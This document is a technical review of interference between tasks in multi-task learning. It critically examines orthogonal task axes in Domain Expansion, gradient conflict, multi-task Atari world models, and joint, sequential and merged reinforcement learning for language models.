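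But adding the difference between q's labels and p's labels to p's labels gives q's labels, so the result doesn't depend on image p. The test therefore measures how well an image's own labels determine its feature vector. A cosine of 0.95 means the rebuilt vector accounts for about 90% of the true vector's squared length. All rebuilt vectors lie in the space spanned by the mean and the five axes, so a typical feature vector has little of its squared length in the other 2,000 or so dimensions.

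The representation may therefore have a low effective rank, which would not harm the five tasks but could leave little information for a sixth, such as naming the object's colour. Huang and colleagues do not report testing it on a task it was not trained for. On rotated digits in Set 2, the plain sum equalled Domain Expansion's composition score of 0.71, even though the plain sum's heads could not predict the angle.

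They suggest that adding the vectors for "chair" and "boat" could represent a new concept. With only one axis for category, the sum is another point on that axis. If chairs are at −2 and boats at 3, the sum is at 1, which may already represent lamps.

### Shuffled, duplicated and added tasks

Three further experiments on ShapeNet varied the tasks or their axes, all with the losses of Set 1.

| Version | Mean error, angles | Accuracy, classes | V-measure, classes | Composition |
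|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.08, 0.08, 0.09 | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.99, 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled axes (second shuffle) | 0.08, 0.08, 0.09 | 0.99, 0.91 | 0.98, 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Five tasks plus copies (originals) | 0.09, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Rotation and identity added later | 0.11, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.87 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.72 |

In the first experiment, Huang and colleagues reassigned the axes among the tasks and retrained from scratch. Most scores stayed the same, so training evidently moves each task's information onto whichever axis the task receives. The paper reports two shuffles but lists the same order for both, so they may be two runs of one assignment.

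The second experiment gave each of the five tasks an exact copy with its own axis, to test whether perpendicular axes harm related tasks. The original tasks did about as well as before. This is surprising because two coordinates that both follow azimuth must be correlated, but coordinates along two eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are always uncorrelated. If the encoder stored azimuth equally strongly on two axes, the next epoch's calculation would replace them with one diagonal axis that has all the variance and another with none. The encoder may have relearned the copies within each epoch, but Huang and colleagues don't report how stable the axes were in this run.

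Tasks that are merely correlated would have a milder version of the problem. Suppose two targets each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the encoder stores each on its own perpendicular axis. The eigenvectors would point along the sum and the difference of the targets, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. This problem comes from using eigenvectors, and fixed perpendicular axes would avoid it. The main ShapeNet experiment does not test for this problem, because its five targets appear to be independent.

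In their third experiment, Huang and colleagues trained on azimuth, elevation and category, then added rotation and identity. They froze the three old axes, removed those components from the features and looked for two new axes in what remained. They also penalised any change in the old coordinates. All three angle errors were 0.03 higher than when training on all five tasks at once, and composition fell from 0.95 to 0.72. They needed the penalty even though the new axes were perpendicular to the old ones, which suggests that perpendicular axes alone do not stop training on new tasks from interfering with old ones.

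### Gradients can still conflict in the encoder

Huang and colleagues write that their loss gradients are "inherently decoupled". This is true of gradients with respect to the features. Let sₘ be the rate at which task m's loss changes with its coordinate aₘ. The gradient of that loss with respect to f is then sₘvₘ. Any two tasks have perpendicular axes, so their gradients are also perpendicular.

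Training, however, changes the encoder's parameters θ. Let J be the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each feature changes with each parameter. By the chain rule, task m's gradient on the parameters is sₘJᵀvₘ, and for a single image its inner product with task n's gradient is

sₘsₙ vₘᵀJJᵀvₙ.

This can be nonzero even when vₘ and vₙ are perpendicular. If JJᵀ were a multiple of the identity matrix, it would be zero for every perpendicular pair, but there is no reason to expect that because most parameters in an encoder affect many features at once.

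Giving each task its own axis can make the tasks compatible, but their gradients can still conflict during training. For example, suppose an encoder has two parameters and two features, f₁ = θ₁ and f₂ = θ₁ + θ₂. Task 1 uses only f₁ and needs it to be higher, while task 2 uses only f₂ and needs it to be lower. Their loss gradients with respect to the parameters are (−1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of −0.71. A step for task 1 alone raises both features by the same amount, which harms task 2. However, a solution for both tasks exists because the two parameters can produce any pair of feature values.

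*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that learn three arithmetic operations with shared layers. The weights of the tasks' heads were almost perpendicular, with cosines below 0.08 in absolute value, but the tasks' gradients had cosines of 0.15 to 0.28. Perpendicular heads therefore did not make the gradients perpendicular, though in this case the gradients happened to agree.

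Mao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Analysis of Multi-Task Learning on a Complex Vision System*, derived the same relation between the two kinds of gradient. They also ran eight multi-task optimisers on a robot-grasping network with each kind. Switching from parameter gradients to feature gradients improved MGDA by 7% to 20% on all six performance measures, but made GradVac, a relative of PCGrad, 8% to 14% worse.

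Even perpendicular parameter gradients would not guarantee good results. Kang found that joint training on alloys caused marked harm although the measured cosines between gradients were almost zero. Kang also points out that when gradients are perpendicular, one task's updates do not help the other.

### Perpendicular or merely separate?

Domain Expansion applies each loss to its own projection and makes the projections perpendicular. To tell which of these changes matters, one would train the same encoder with a learned projection for each task and no constraint on the angles between the projections. Huang and colleagues did not run this control.

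In principle, separate axes are enough, even if they are not perpendicular. Suppose two axes are 60° apart, along (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). To give task 1 a coordinate of 3 and task 2 a coordinate of 1, the encoder can output roughly (3, −0.57). It can produce any other pair of coordinates in the same way, as long as the axes are not parallel. With perpendicular axes, though, changing the features along one axis does not change the other coordinates, and the encoder does not need the very large features that nearly parallel axes would require.

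Learned axes might turn out almost perpendicular anyway, since two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02. The control's results should therefore include the angles between the learned axes, and a further version should fix those angles at, say, 60°.

*RotoGrad* (Javaloy and Valera, 2021) contains the nearest published comparison. The method multiplies the shared features by a different rotation matrix for each task before they reach that task's head. It trains these matrices to align the tasks' gradients, not to lower the tasks' losses. As a control, Javaloy and Valera added a matrix with the same number of parameters for each task to an ordinary network, and trained it to lower the loss. The table shows the median percentage change over five runs on NYUv2, relative to single-task networks. Positive numbers are improvements.

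| Method | Segmentation | Depth | Surface angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −0.9 | 16.8 | −25.0 |
| Plain training, extra matrices | −2.7 | 20.6 | −25.7 |
| Rotations that align gradients | 3.3 | 20.5 | −6.6 |
| IMTL, no extra matrices | 1.9 | 21.4 | −6.7 |

A separate learned matrix for each task did not improve results on surface angles, the task that joint training harmed. Aligning the gradients removed most of the harm, but IMTL's reweighting did too, without extra matrices. A learned projection for each task might help much more on ShapeNet, where the losses acted directly on the features. In Javaloy and Valera's network, the losses acted on the outputs of trained heads, which could already disregard some directions.

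A study of liver images, by a different group from the one behind Domain Expansion, seems to show that perpendicular directions matter. In *Parameter-Efficient Subspace Decoupling ViT for Mitigating Multi-Task Negative Transfer in Histological Scoring*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score swollen cells, fat and inflammation in mouse livers. Each task had its own adapter, a small trainable module inside a frozen network. A penalty on the overlap between the adapters' input directions pushed those directions towards being perpendicular.

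| Penalty weight | Accuracy, fat | Accuracy, swollen cells | Accuracy, inflammation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 0.922 | 0.672 |
| 0.01 | 0.863 | 0.942 | 0.746 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.963 | 0.826 |
| 1 | 0.853 | 0.932 | 0.450 |

Without the penalty, the adapters were separate but free to overlap, and accuracy was lower on all three tasks than with a penalty weight of 0.1. It is hard to see how the penalty could have reduced interference, though, because the shared network was frozen and each task apparently trained only its own adapter and head, so the tasks had no trainable parameters in common. The penalty also falls when the adapters' weights shrink, so it may have helped by limiting overfitting on a set of only 3,192 image patches. Huang, Li and colleagues compared their method with single-task networks of an older design, and they examined the features only through heatmaps.

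### What one number can hold

One axis can store many classes, provided the noise is small compared with the gaps between them. Suppose an encoder places class 1 at coordinate 1, class 2 at 2, and so on. A linear head that gives class k the score k·a − k²/2 always picks the class nearest to the coordinate a.

Some targets do not fit on a line. Views from 1° and 359° are nearly identical, but a line that follows the angle puts them at opposite ends. The ShapeNet experiment avoided this problem by using only half a circle. A line also cannot represent every kind of uncertainty. If chairs lie at 1, boats at 3 and lamps at 5, an object that could be a chair or a lamp has no suitable place, because the midpoint means "boat". Probabilities over ten classes need nine numbers in general, and a depth estimate for every pixel needs far more.

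The weaker identity accuracy in Set 2 may be part of this drawback. The contrastive loss pushes all classes apart, but when classes lie on a line, most pairs have other classes between them. Using several axes for each task would be an obvious remedy, but Huang and colleagues tested only one axis per task.

### Other ways to separate tasks

Some methods separate tasks without assigning them axes in the final features. *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025) gives each task its own normalisation layers, which rescale the features inside an otherwise shared network. It reports that this change alone performs competitively with more elaborate designs. *OrthoTryOn* (2026), a method for generating fashion images, places a fixed random rotation for each task inside a low-rank update to the network's weights. Its analysis covers parameter gradients and shows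 that interference between tasks in a single training step shrinks in proportion to 1/r, where r is the rank of the update.

Tasks can also separate without a constraint forcing them apart. *JIVEAdapter* (2026) gives language tasks one joint subspace and each task its own individual subspace. Training keeps the individual subspaces perpendicular to the joint one but not to each other, yet they ended up overlapping little. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021), which compares single-task with multi-task networks, found that separate factors emerge naturally during multi-task training. The theory of Vafidis and colleagues predicts this only under certain conditions, including enough tasks and flat boundaries between the classes.

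Another option is to add private features for each task. These can increase the statistical dependence that remains between the tasks' labels once the features are known, although Khan argues that they can only reduce it. For example, if two labels are independent random bits and a private feature is their XOR, knowing that feature makes the labels completely dependent. But extra features cannot increase the uncertainty about any one label, so they cannot worsen information loss.

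Mao and colleagues tested whether optimisers that separate features by task also perform better. They measured how strongly each task's loss responded to each feature, and treated the features as well separated if each one mattered mainly to one task. They then ranked the optimisers by this measure and by test scores. For segmentation, the two rankings agreed on 65% to 69% of pairs, compared with 51% to 60% when they ranked by gradient angle instead of separation. For locating objects, the gradient angle ranking agreed more closely with test scores. They counted a reversed ranking as agreement too, which makes 50% the lowest possible figure, so the link between separation and performance is weak.

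The best-controlled recent comparison is in *CRLoMTL* (Agiza, Shaffee and colleagues, 2026). They trained a separate low-rank weight update for each task on a frozen image network. After each round, they found a few directions that the updates shared, projected every update onto those directions and averaged the results. This discards what is specific to each task, which is almost the opposite of Domain Expansion. The finished network has one shared encoder, with no task-specific parts before the decoders.

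Giving each task's update its own direction improved results on four pixel-labelling tasks by an average of 2.77% over single-task networks with the same backbone. A single low-rank update shared by all tasks was 0.60% worse than the single-task networks, while averaging separately trained updates was 2.50% better. Most of the benefit therefore came from training the updates separately, and choosing their directions added little. The score for segmenting human body parts still fell from 61.93 to 60.43. Agiza and colleagues measured the angles between weight updates but did not probe the features, so it is unclear whether the encoder had lost information about body parts.

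## Does it happen in agents and language models trained on many tasks?

Agents and language models trained on many tasks sometimes perform worse because the tasks interfere, but there is little evidence that their shared features lose information. In an agent that learned eight Atari games at once, the effective rank of the features fell as scores fell on the harder games, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. Small language models trained jointly usually scored within a few points of separate specialist models and sometimes beat them. Training on one domain after another damaged some skills more, but that is a different failure because the earlier domain's loss no longer affects the updates.

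### Eight Atari games in one network

In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of UniZero, an existing world model, on eight games. A world model is a network that predicts the results of actions so that an agent can plan ahead. UniZero's encoder turns each game screen into a latent vector, and a transformer then predicts the next latent vector, the reward, the value of the position and a good action. The games shared the encoder and transformer but had separate heads.

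The agent learned Pong and Hero without trouble. In Seaquest and ChopperCommand, its scores rose at first and then collapsed late in training. Three internal measurements changed along with the scores:

- More of the transformer's neurons became dormant, meaning that their activation was close to zero.
- The latent vectors grew much longer.
- The effective rank of a hidden layer, measured on 256 sequences of play, fell.

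Pu and colleagues call this plasticity collapse because the network seems to lose its ability to keep learning. They suggest that gradients from different games cancel, so the network gets only weak updates and its features shrink into a few directions. Neurons then stop activating, and an inactive neuron receives no gradient that could reactivate it. The few features that remain active grow to compensate. The team presents the weakening of the updates as a hypothesis, and the rest of the explanation depends on it.

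### Why the falling rank is only a correlation

The falling scores could be causing the fall in rank. An agent that plays Seaquest badly dies early and sees fewer kinds of scene, so its features may vary less even if the encoder hasn't changed. Measuring rank on a fixed set of recorded screens would rule this out.

Both changes could also come from how a world model learns. One of its losses trains the network to predict its own next latent vector, and this loss had a weight of 10, compared with 0.5 or 1 for the others. As in self-supervised learning, an encoder can lower such a loss by making its features less varied. The same loss applies when the network learns a single game, so rank might fall there too. Pu and colleagues report rank only for the jointly trained network.

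In an experiment that comes closer to testing a cause, they replaced the usual normalisation of the latent vector with SimNorm, which splits the vector into groups of eight positive numbers that add up to 1. This limits the vector's length, and it prevented the scores from collapsing. The growth in length may therefore have contributed to the collapse, although SimNorm also restricts the features in other ways. Even without the collapse, the agent's final scores were disappointing.

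To test whether lost features caused the lower scores, one could save copies of the network from before and after the drop in Seaquest, then train probes on each copy to predict enemy positions or remaining oxygen from the same recorded screens. If the probes were still accurate after the drop, the encoder would have kept the information, and the problem would be in the transformer or the heads. One could also revive the dormant neurons, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the scores recovered.

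### The mixture-of-experts remedy

Replacing the transformer's feed-forward layers with mixture-of-experts layers gave the largest and most consistent improvement on the eight games, with few dormant neurons and stable latent vectors. Each new layer contains nine expert networks. One processes every input, and a learned router picks one of the other eight at a time, so different games can use different parameters. Giving the network a label for each game barely helped in the long run. A multi-task optimiser helped on some games but made each step about 40% slower.

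Pu and colleagues built their final model, ScaleZero, around these layers and trained it on 26 games. In the table, a score of 0 means random play and 1 means human performance.

| Method | Networks | Total parameters | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniZero, one game each | 26 | 1,139 million | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| UniZero, joint training | 1 | 160 million | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| ScaleZero, joint training | 1 | 366 million | 0.39 | 0.16 |

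Joint training lowered UniZero's mean score by about 18%, and ScaleZero recovered that loss. The median did not improve, so the gain came from only some of the games. On 18 simulated control tasks, ScaleZero averaged 769.7, close to the 787.2 of separate networks, but its score for spinning an object with a finger fell from 810.7 to 574.2.

It is unclear whether the experts helped by separating the games or by adding capacity. In the 26-game comparison, ScaleZero's transformer had 255 million parameters and UniZero's had 57 million, although both used about 56 million for any one input. The two models also had different image encoders and normalisation. A dense network with 255 million parameters would be a useful control, as would a router that assigns inputs to experts at random.

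The gradient measurements are also inconclusive. The worst conflict between any two games was lower with experts, both inside the new layers and at their input. Part of this drop is automatic, because games that use different experts share no expert parameters, so their gradients can't conflict there. At the output of the shared encoder, conflict was about the same with and without experts. If the experts kept the latent vectors from collapsing, they apparently did so without reducing conflict in the encoder's features.

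Pu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on conflict in a mixture-of-experts layer, but it is of little use early in training. When eight games each pick one of eight experts at random, at least two games share an expert 99.8% of the time, so the limit is 99.8% of the worst conflict on a single expert. With 26 games, some must share, so the limit isn't reduced. It becomes useful only after the router has learned to separate the games. For example, if two games use two experts each and have one in common, the limit falls to a quarter of that worst conflict.

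### Joint training, sequential training and merging

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they want one model to be good at mathematics, programming and conversation. Many now use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question and training makes the better ones more likely. They can combine domains in three ways:

- **Joint training** mixes questions from all domains throughout training.
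- **Sequential training** finishes one domain before starting the next.
- **Merging** trains a separate specialist for each domain, then combines their weights or trains a new model to imitate them.

These can turn out differently even in a model with one parameter θ. Suppose task 1 has a loss of 100(θ − 1)² and task 2 has a loss of θ². Two specialist models, one trained on each task, start from the same point, and each reaches the minimum of its own loss.

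| Method | Final θ | Task 1 loss | Task 2 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Task 1, then task 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Task 2, then task 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two specialists | 0.5 | 25 | 0.25 |

Joint training preserves performance on task 1 because any move away from θ = 1 steeply raises the summed loss. When task 2 is trained last, only its loss determines the updates, so training greatly increases the loss on task 1 while slightly reducing the loss on task 2. This effect, called forgetting, depends on the order of the tasks and can occur even when joint training would find a good solution for both.

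*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as models trained on several domains jointly, and GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash as models whose developers trained specialists and then combined them. The three studies below compare such methods in models with four to eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. Two measure scores, output probabilities, gradients or weights. Only the third, a perturbation study of Qwen3-4B, examines activations. It compares which neurons are active but does not measure rank or fit probes.

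### Joint training often matches the specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million example answers. It then trained five copies with reinforcement learning for 400 steps each, one copy per domain: mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. A sixth copy had 1,000 steps on all five domains together. It merged the specialists by distillation, in which a single student model wrote answers and learned to match the word probabilities of the specialist for each domain.

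| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist in that domain | Distilled from specialists | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 56.04 | 77.66 | 80.57 | 81.20 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 51.30 | 70.42 | 74.48 | 73.39 |
| LiveCodeBench v5, code | 55.92 | 65.00 | 63.31 | 63.21 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, code | 52.00 | 58.86 | 58.86 | 56.57 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, science | 5.75 | 6.26 | 7.25 | 7.18 |
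| GPQA-Diamond, science | 42.68 | 53.79 | 55.18 | 53.62 |
| IFEval, instructions | 79.48 | 90.94 | 93.90 | 93.53 |
| IFBench, instructions | 38.44 | 59.52 | 59.18 | 61.22 |
| BFCL v3, tool use | 50.05 | 59.14 | 61.37 | 60.74 |

The jointly trained model beat the relevant specialist on six of the nine benchmarks. Its largest deficit was 2.29 points, in code. Its training used 58.3% of the combined computing time for the specialists and distillation. When each specialist had only 200 steps, to make the total number of steps equal, joint training beat the merged model by an average of 4.15 points.

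Distillation is a form of joint training, since one student learns all five domains at once. Merging the specialists' weights directly avoids this. Averaging the weights of the five specialists gave a mean score of 53.74, well below the 61.18 of joint training. A more careful method, which drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts in sign between the rest, reached 61.00. But merging can also cause interference. Merging the mathematics and code specialists this way raised AIME 2024 from 77.66 to 80.29 but lowered LiveCodeBench v5 from 65.00 to 60.42.

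Averages can hide losses on individual problems. According to the text of *To Mix or To Merge*, joint training beat mathematics-only training on 16 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, lost on 11 and tied on 3, but the paper's table of results shows 12 wins, 9 losses and 9 ties. Rounding can't explain the difference, because each model tried every problem 64 times, so any two different success rates differ by at least 1/64, or about 1.6 percentage points.

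By either count, joint training shifted success among problems more than it raised success on all of them. Three problems improved by 41 to 50 points each, which is more than the net gain over the other model. Two others got worse by more than 20 points each. These changes could come from training on the other domains or just from variation between training runs. A second mathematics-only run would help to tell which.

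The jointly trained model did show a large deficit on one test, in which each model read its own reasoning, without the final answer, and judged whether that reasoning supported a correct answer. It averaged 58.1 over four benchmarks, compared with 83.3 before reinforcement learning, 77.0 to 91.1 for the specialists, and 81.0 for the distilled model. No reward trained this skill directly, which may be why it declined during joint training.

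The decline could have simpler explanations, though. The jointly trained model had 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning and each specialist had 400, so longer training could have caused it. The scoring also treated any verdict in the wrong format as a rejection. On IFEval, the joint model scored 27.5 as a judge, although about 93% of its answers were correct. If the score is the share of correct verdicts, a judge that approved every answer would have scored about 93, so the joint model must have rejected most of its own correct answers or given its verdicts in the wrong format. Either could happen without a loss of information in its features.

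### Forgetting and rigidity

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, compared all three approaches on mathematics and general chat. (They are a different group from the Cai and colleagues who analysed shared linear features.) A rule checked the mathematics answers, and a separate model scored the chat replies. The table gives average scores for Qwen-2.5-7B, with two passes through the data for each domain.

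| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Joint training | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Joint training with modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 |
| Averaged weights | 59.6 | 6.9 |

Cai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from sequential training. Forgetting is a loss of performance in the first domain. For example, training on mathematics after chat lowered the chat score from 47.9 to 41.0. Rigidity is a failure to learn the second domain as well as a specialist does. When mathematics came first, the model reached only 38.3 in chat, 9.6 points below the chat specialist. When chat came first, the model scored just 0.9 points below the mathematics specialist in mathematics.

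One proposed explanation for the rigidity is low entropy in the model's word choices. This entropy usually falls during mathematics training and rises during chat training. A model that starts chat training with low entropy produces fewer kinds of reply, so it is less likely to find better ones. This would limit learning even if the model's features contained everything chat requires.

Some apparent forgetting may be a change in how the model formats its answers. When the team trained on mathematics without a strict reward for format, mathematics scores fell sharply during later chat training, but they held up with the strict reward. In an experiment with three domains, training on mathematics, then chat, then instruction following left a mathematics score of 0.9, whereas starting with chat and then mathematics left 59.9. The low-scoring model had earlier solved most primary-school problems,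 so it could probably still do arithmetic but no longer gave its answers in the form the scoring program expected.

The jointly trained model also did worse than the chat specialist, but almost all of the difference came from one of the three chat benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares replies with reference answers, the joint model scored 26.2 against the specialist's 57.2. On the other two, it scored 47.1 and 40.7 against the specialist's 44.7 and 41.7. A broad loss of conversational ability should have shown up on all three.

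The modular surgery in the table applies PCGrad, which removes conflicting gradient components, separately to each part of the transformer, so a conflict in one layer doesn't change the updates to the others. The surgery raised the overall average by 4.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. But adding instruction following to the training data nearly eliminated the advantage on Qwen, where surgery averaged 45.0 and plain joint training 44.6. Plain joint training on the three domains scored 49.3 in chat, higher than the chat specialist. The interference between mathematics and chat therefore depended on what else was in the training data.

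*MCPDisCo* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of surgery to an agent with separate rewards for its reasoning and its use of external tools. The agent completed 26.32% of the tasks in one benchmark, up from 15.79% before training. That comparison shows that the whole method worked, but not how much the two objectives would have harmed each other without the surgery.

### Damage that a short refresh repairs

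In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-4B on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. They also trained four specialist models and a joint model. Finally, they briefly retrained the sequentially trained model on mathematics.

| Domain | Before training | Specialist | After its own stage | End of sequence | Joint training | After mathematics refresh |
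|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 29.57 | 52.67 | 52.67 | 50.47 | 48.61 | 51.05 |
| Mathematics | 43.19 | 66.84 | 66.49 | 57.66 | 64.80 | 66.04 |
| Question answering | 60.64 | 63.31 | 62.34 | 62.34 | 62.11 | 62.49 |
| Creative writing | 82.44 | 86.24 | 86.52 | 86.52 | 86.97 | 85.96 |

Joint training scored 1.2 to 4.1 points below the specialists in three domains, but kept most of the gains in mathematics and code. Sequential training hurt mathematics more than joint training did, and code less. All these figures come from single training runs, and Ding and colleagues advise caution about small differences.

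Most of the drop in the mathematics score came from training on question answering, which lowered it from 66.49 to 59.90. Yet the specialist in question answering improved at mathematics, from 43.19 to 55.31. The same training data helped a model that was weak in mathematics and harmed one that was strong, so whether two domains interfere depends partly on what the model has already learned.

The overall gradients showed no early sign of this, much as in Lin and colleagues' cross-step experiment. During joint training, the cosine between the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed near zero, though within individual parts of the network the two gradients consistently conflicted or agreed.

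In each layer, Ding and colleagues then found the 10% of neurons that were most active on each domain and the 10% that each specialist's training had changed most. They measured the overlap between two domains' sets by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. For the most active neurons, mathematics and question answering had an overlap of 0.515, so about 68% of the neurons in one set were also in the other. For the most changed neurons, every pair of domains had an overlap below 0.19.

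They conclude that domains mostly change different neurons but can still interfere by changing neurons that another domain uses. The sets of changed neurons still overlap more than chance, since two random sets would overlap by only about 0.05. *To Mix or To Merge* also found more overlap than chance when it compared all the weights that training changed in one layer, at 0.45 to 0.48 against 0.18 for random sets.

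To test their account, Ding and colleagues took the model that had just finished training on question answering and restored some of its weights to their values from before that stage. They chose neurons that mathematics and question answering both used, that training on question answering had changed strongly, and that the two domains had pushed in opposing directions. Restoring 1.3% of the units recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics score, while restoring the same number at random lowered the score slightly. Restoring a wider selection of 9.8% of the units, including attention units, recovered 57.4% of the loss. The question-answering score fell by only 0.13 points.

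This is good evidence that a small part of the network accounts for much of the damage. It doesn't show that the damaged model still contained the missing information, because the restored weights came from the earlier model and could have contained that information themselves.

The short refresh is more suggestive because it used no old weights. It raised the mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04, which would be easy to explain if most of the necessary features had survived. But the refresh trained the model on mathematics again, so it could have rebuilt lost features. To separate these possibilities, one could freeze copies of the model from before and after the question-answering stage and test whether probes can recover the intermediate results of the same worked problems from each.
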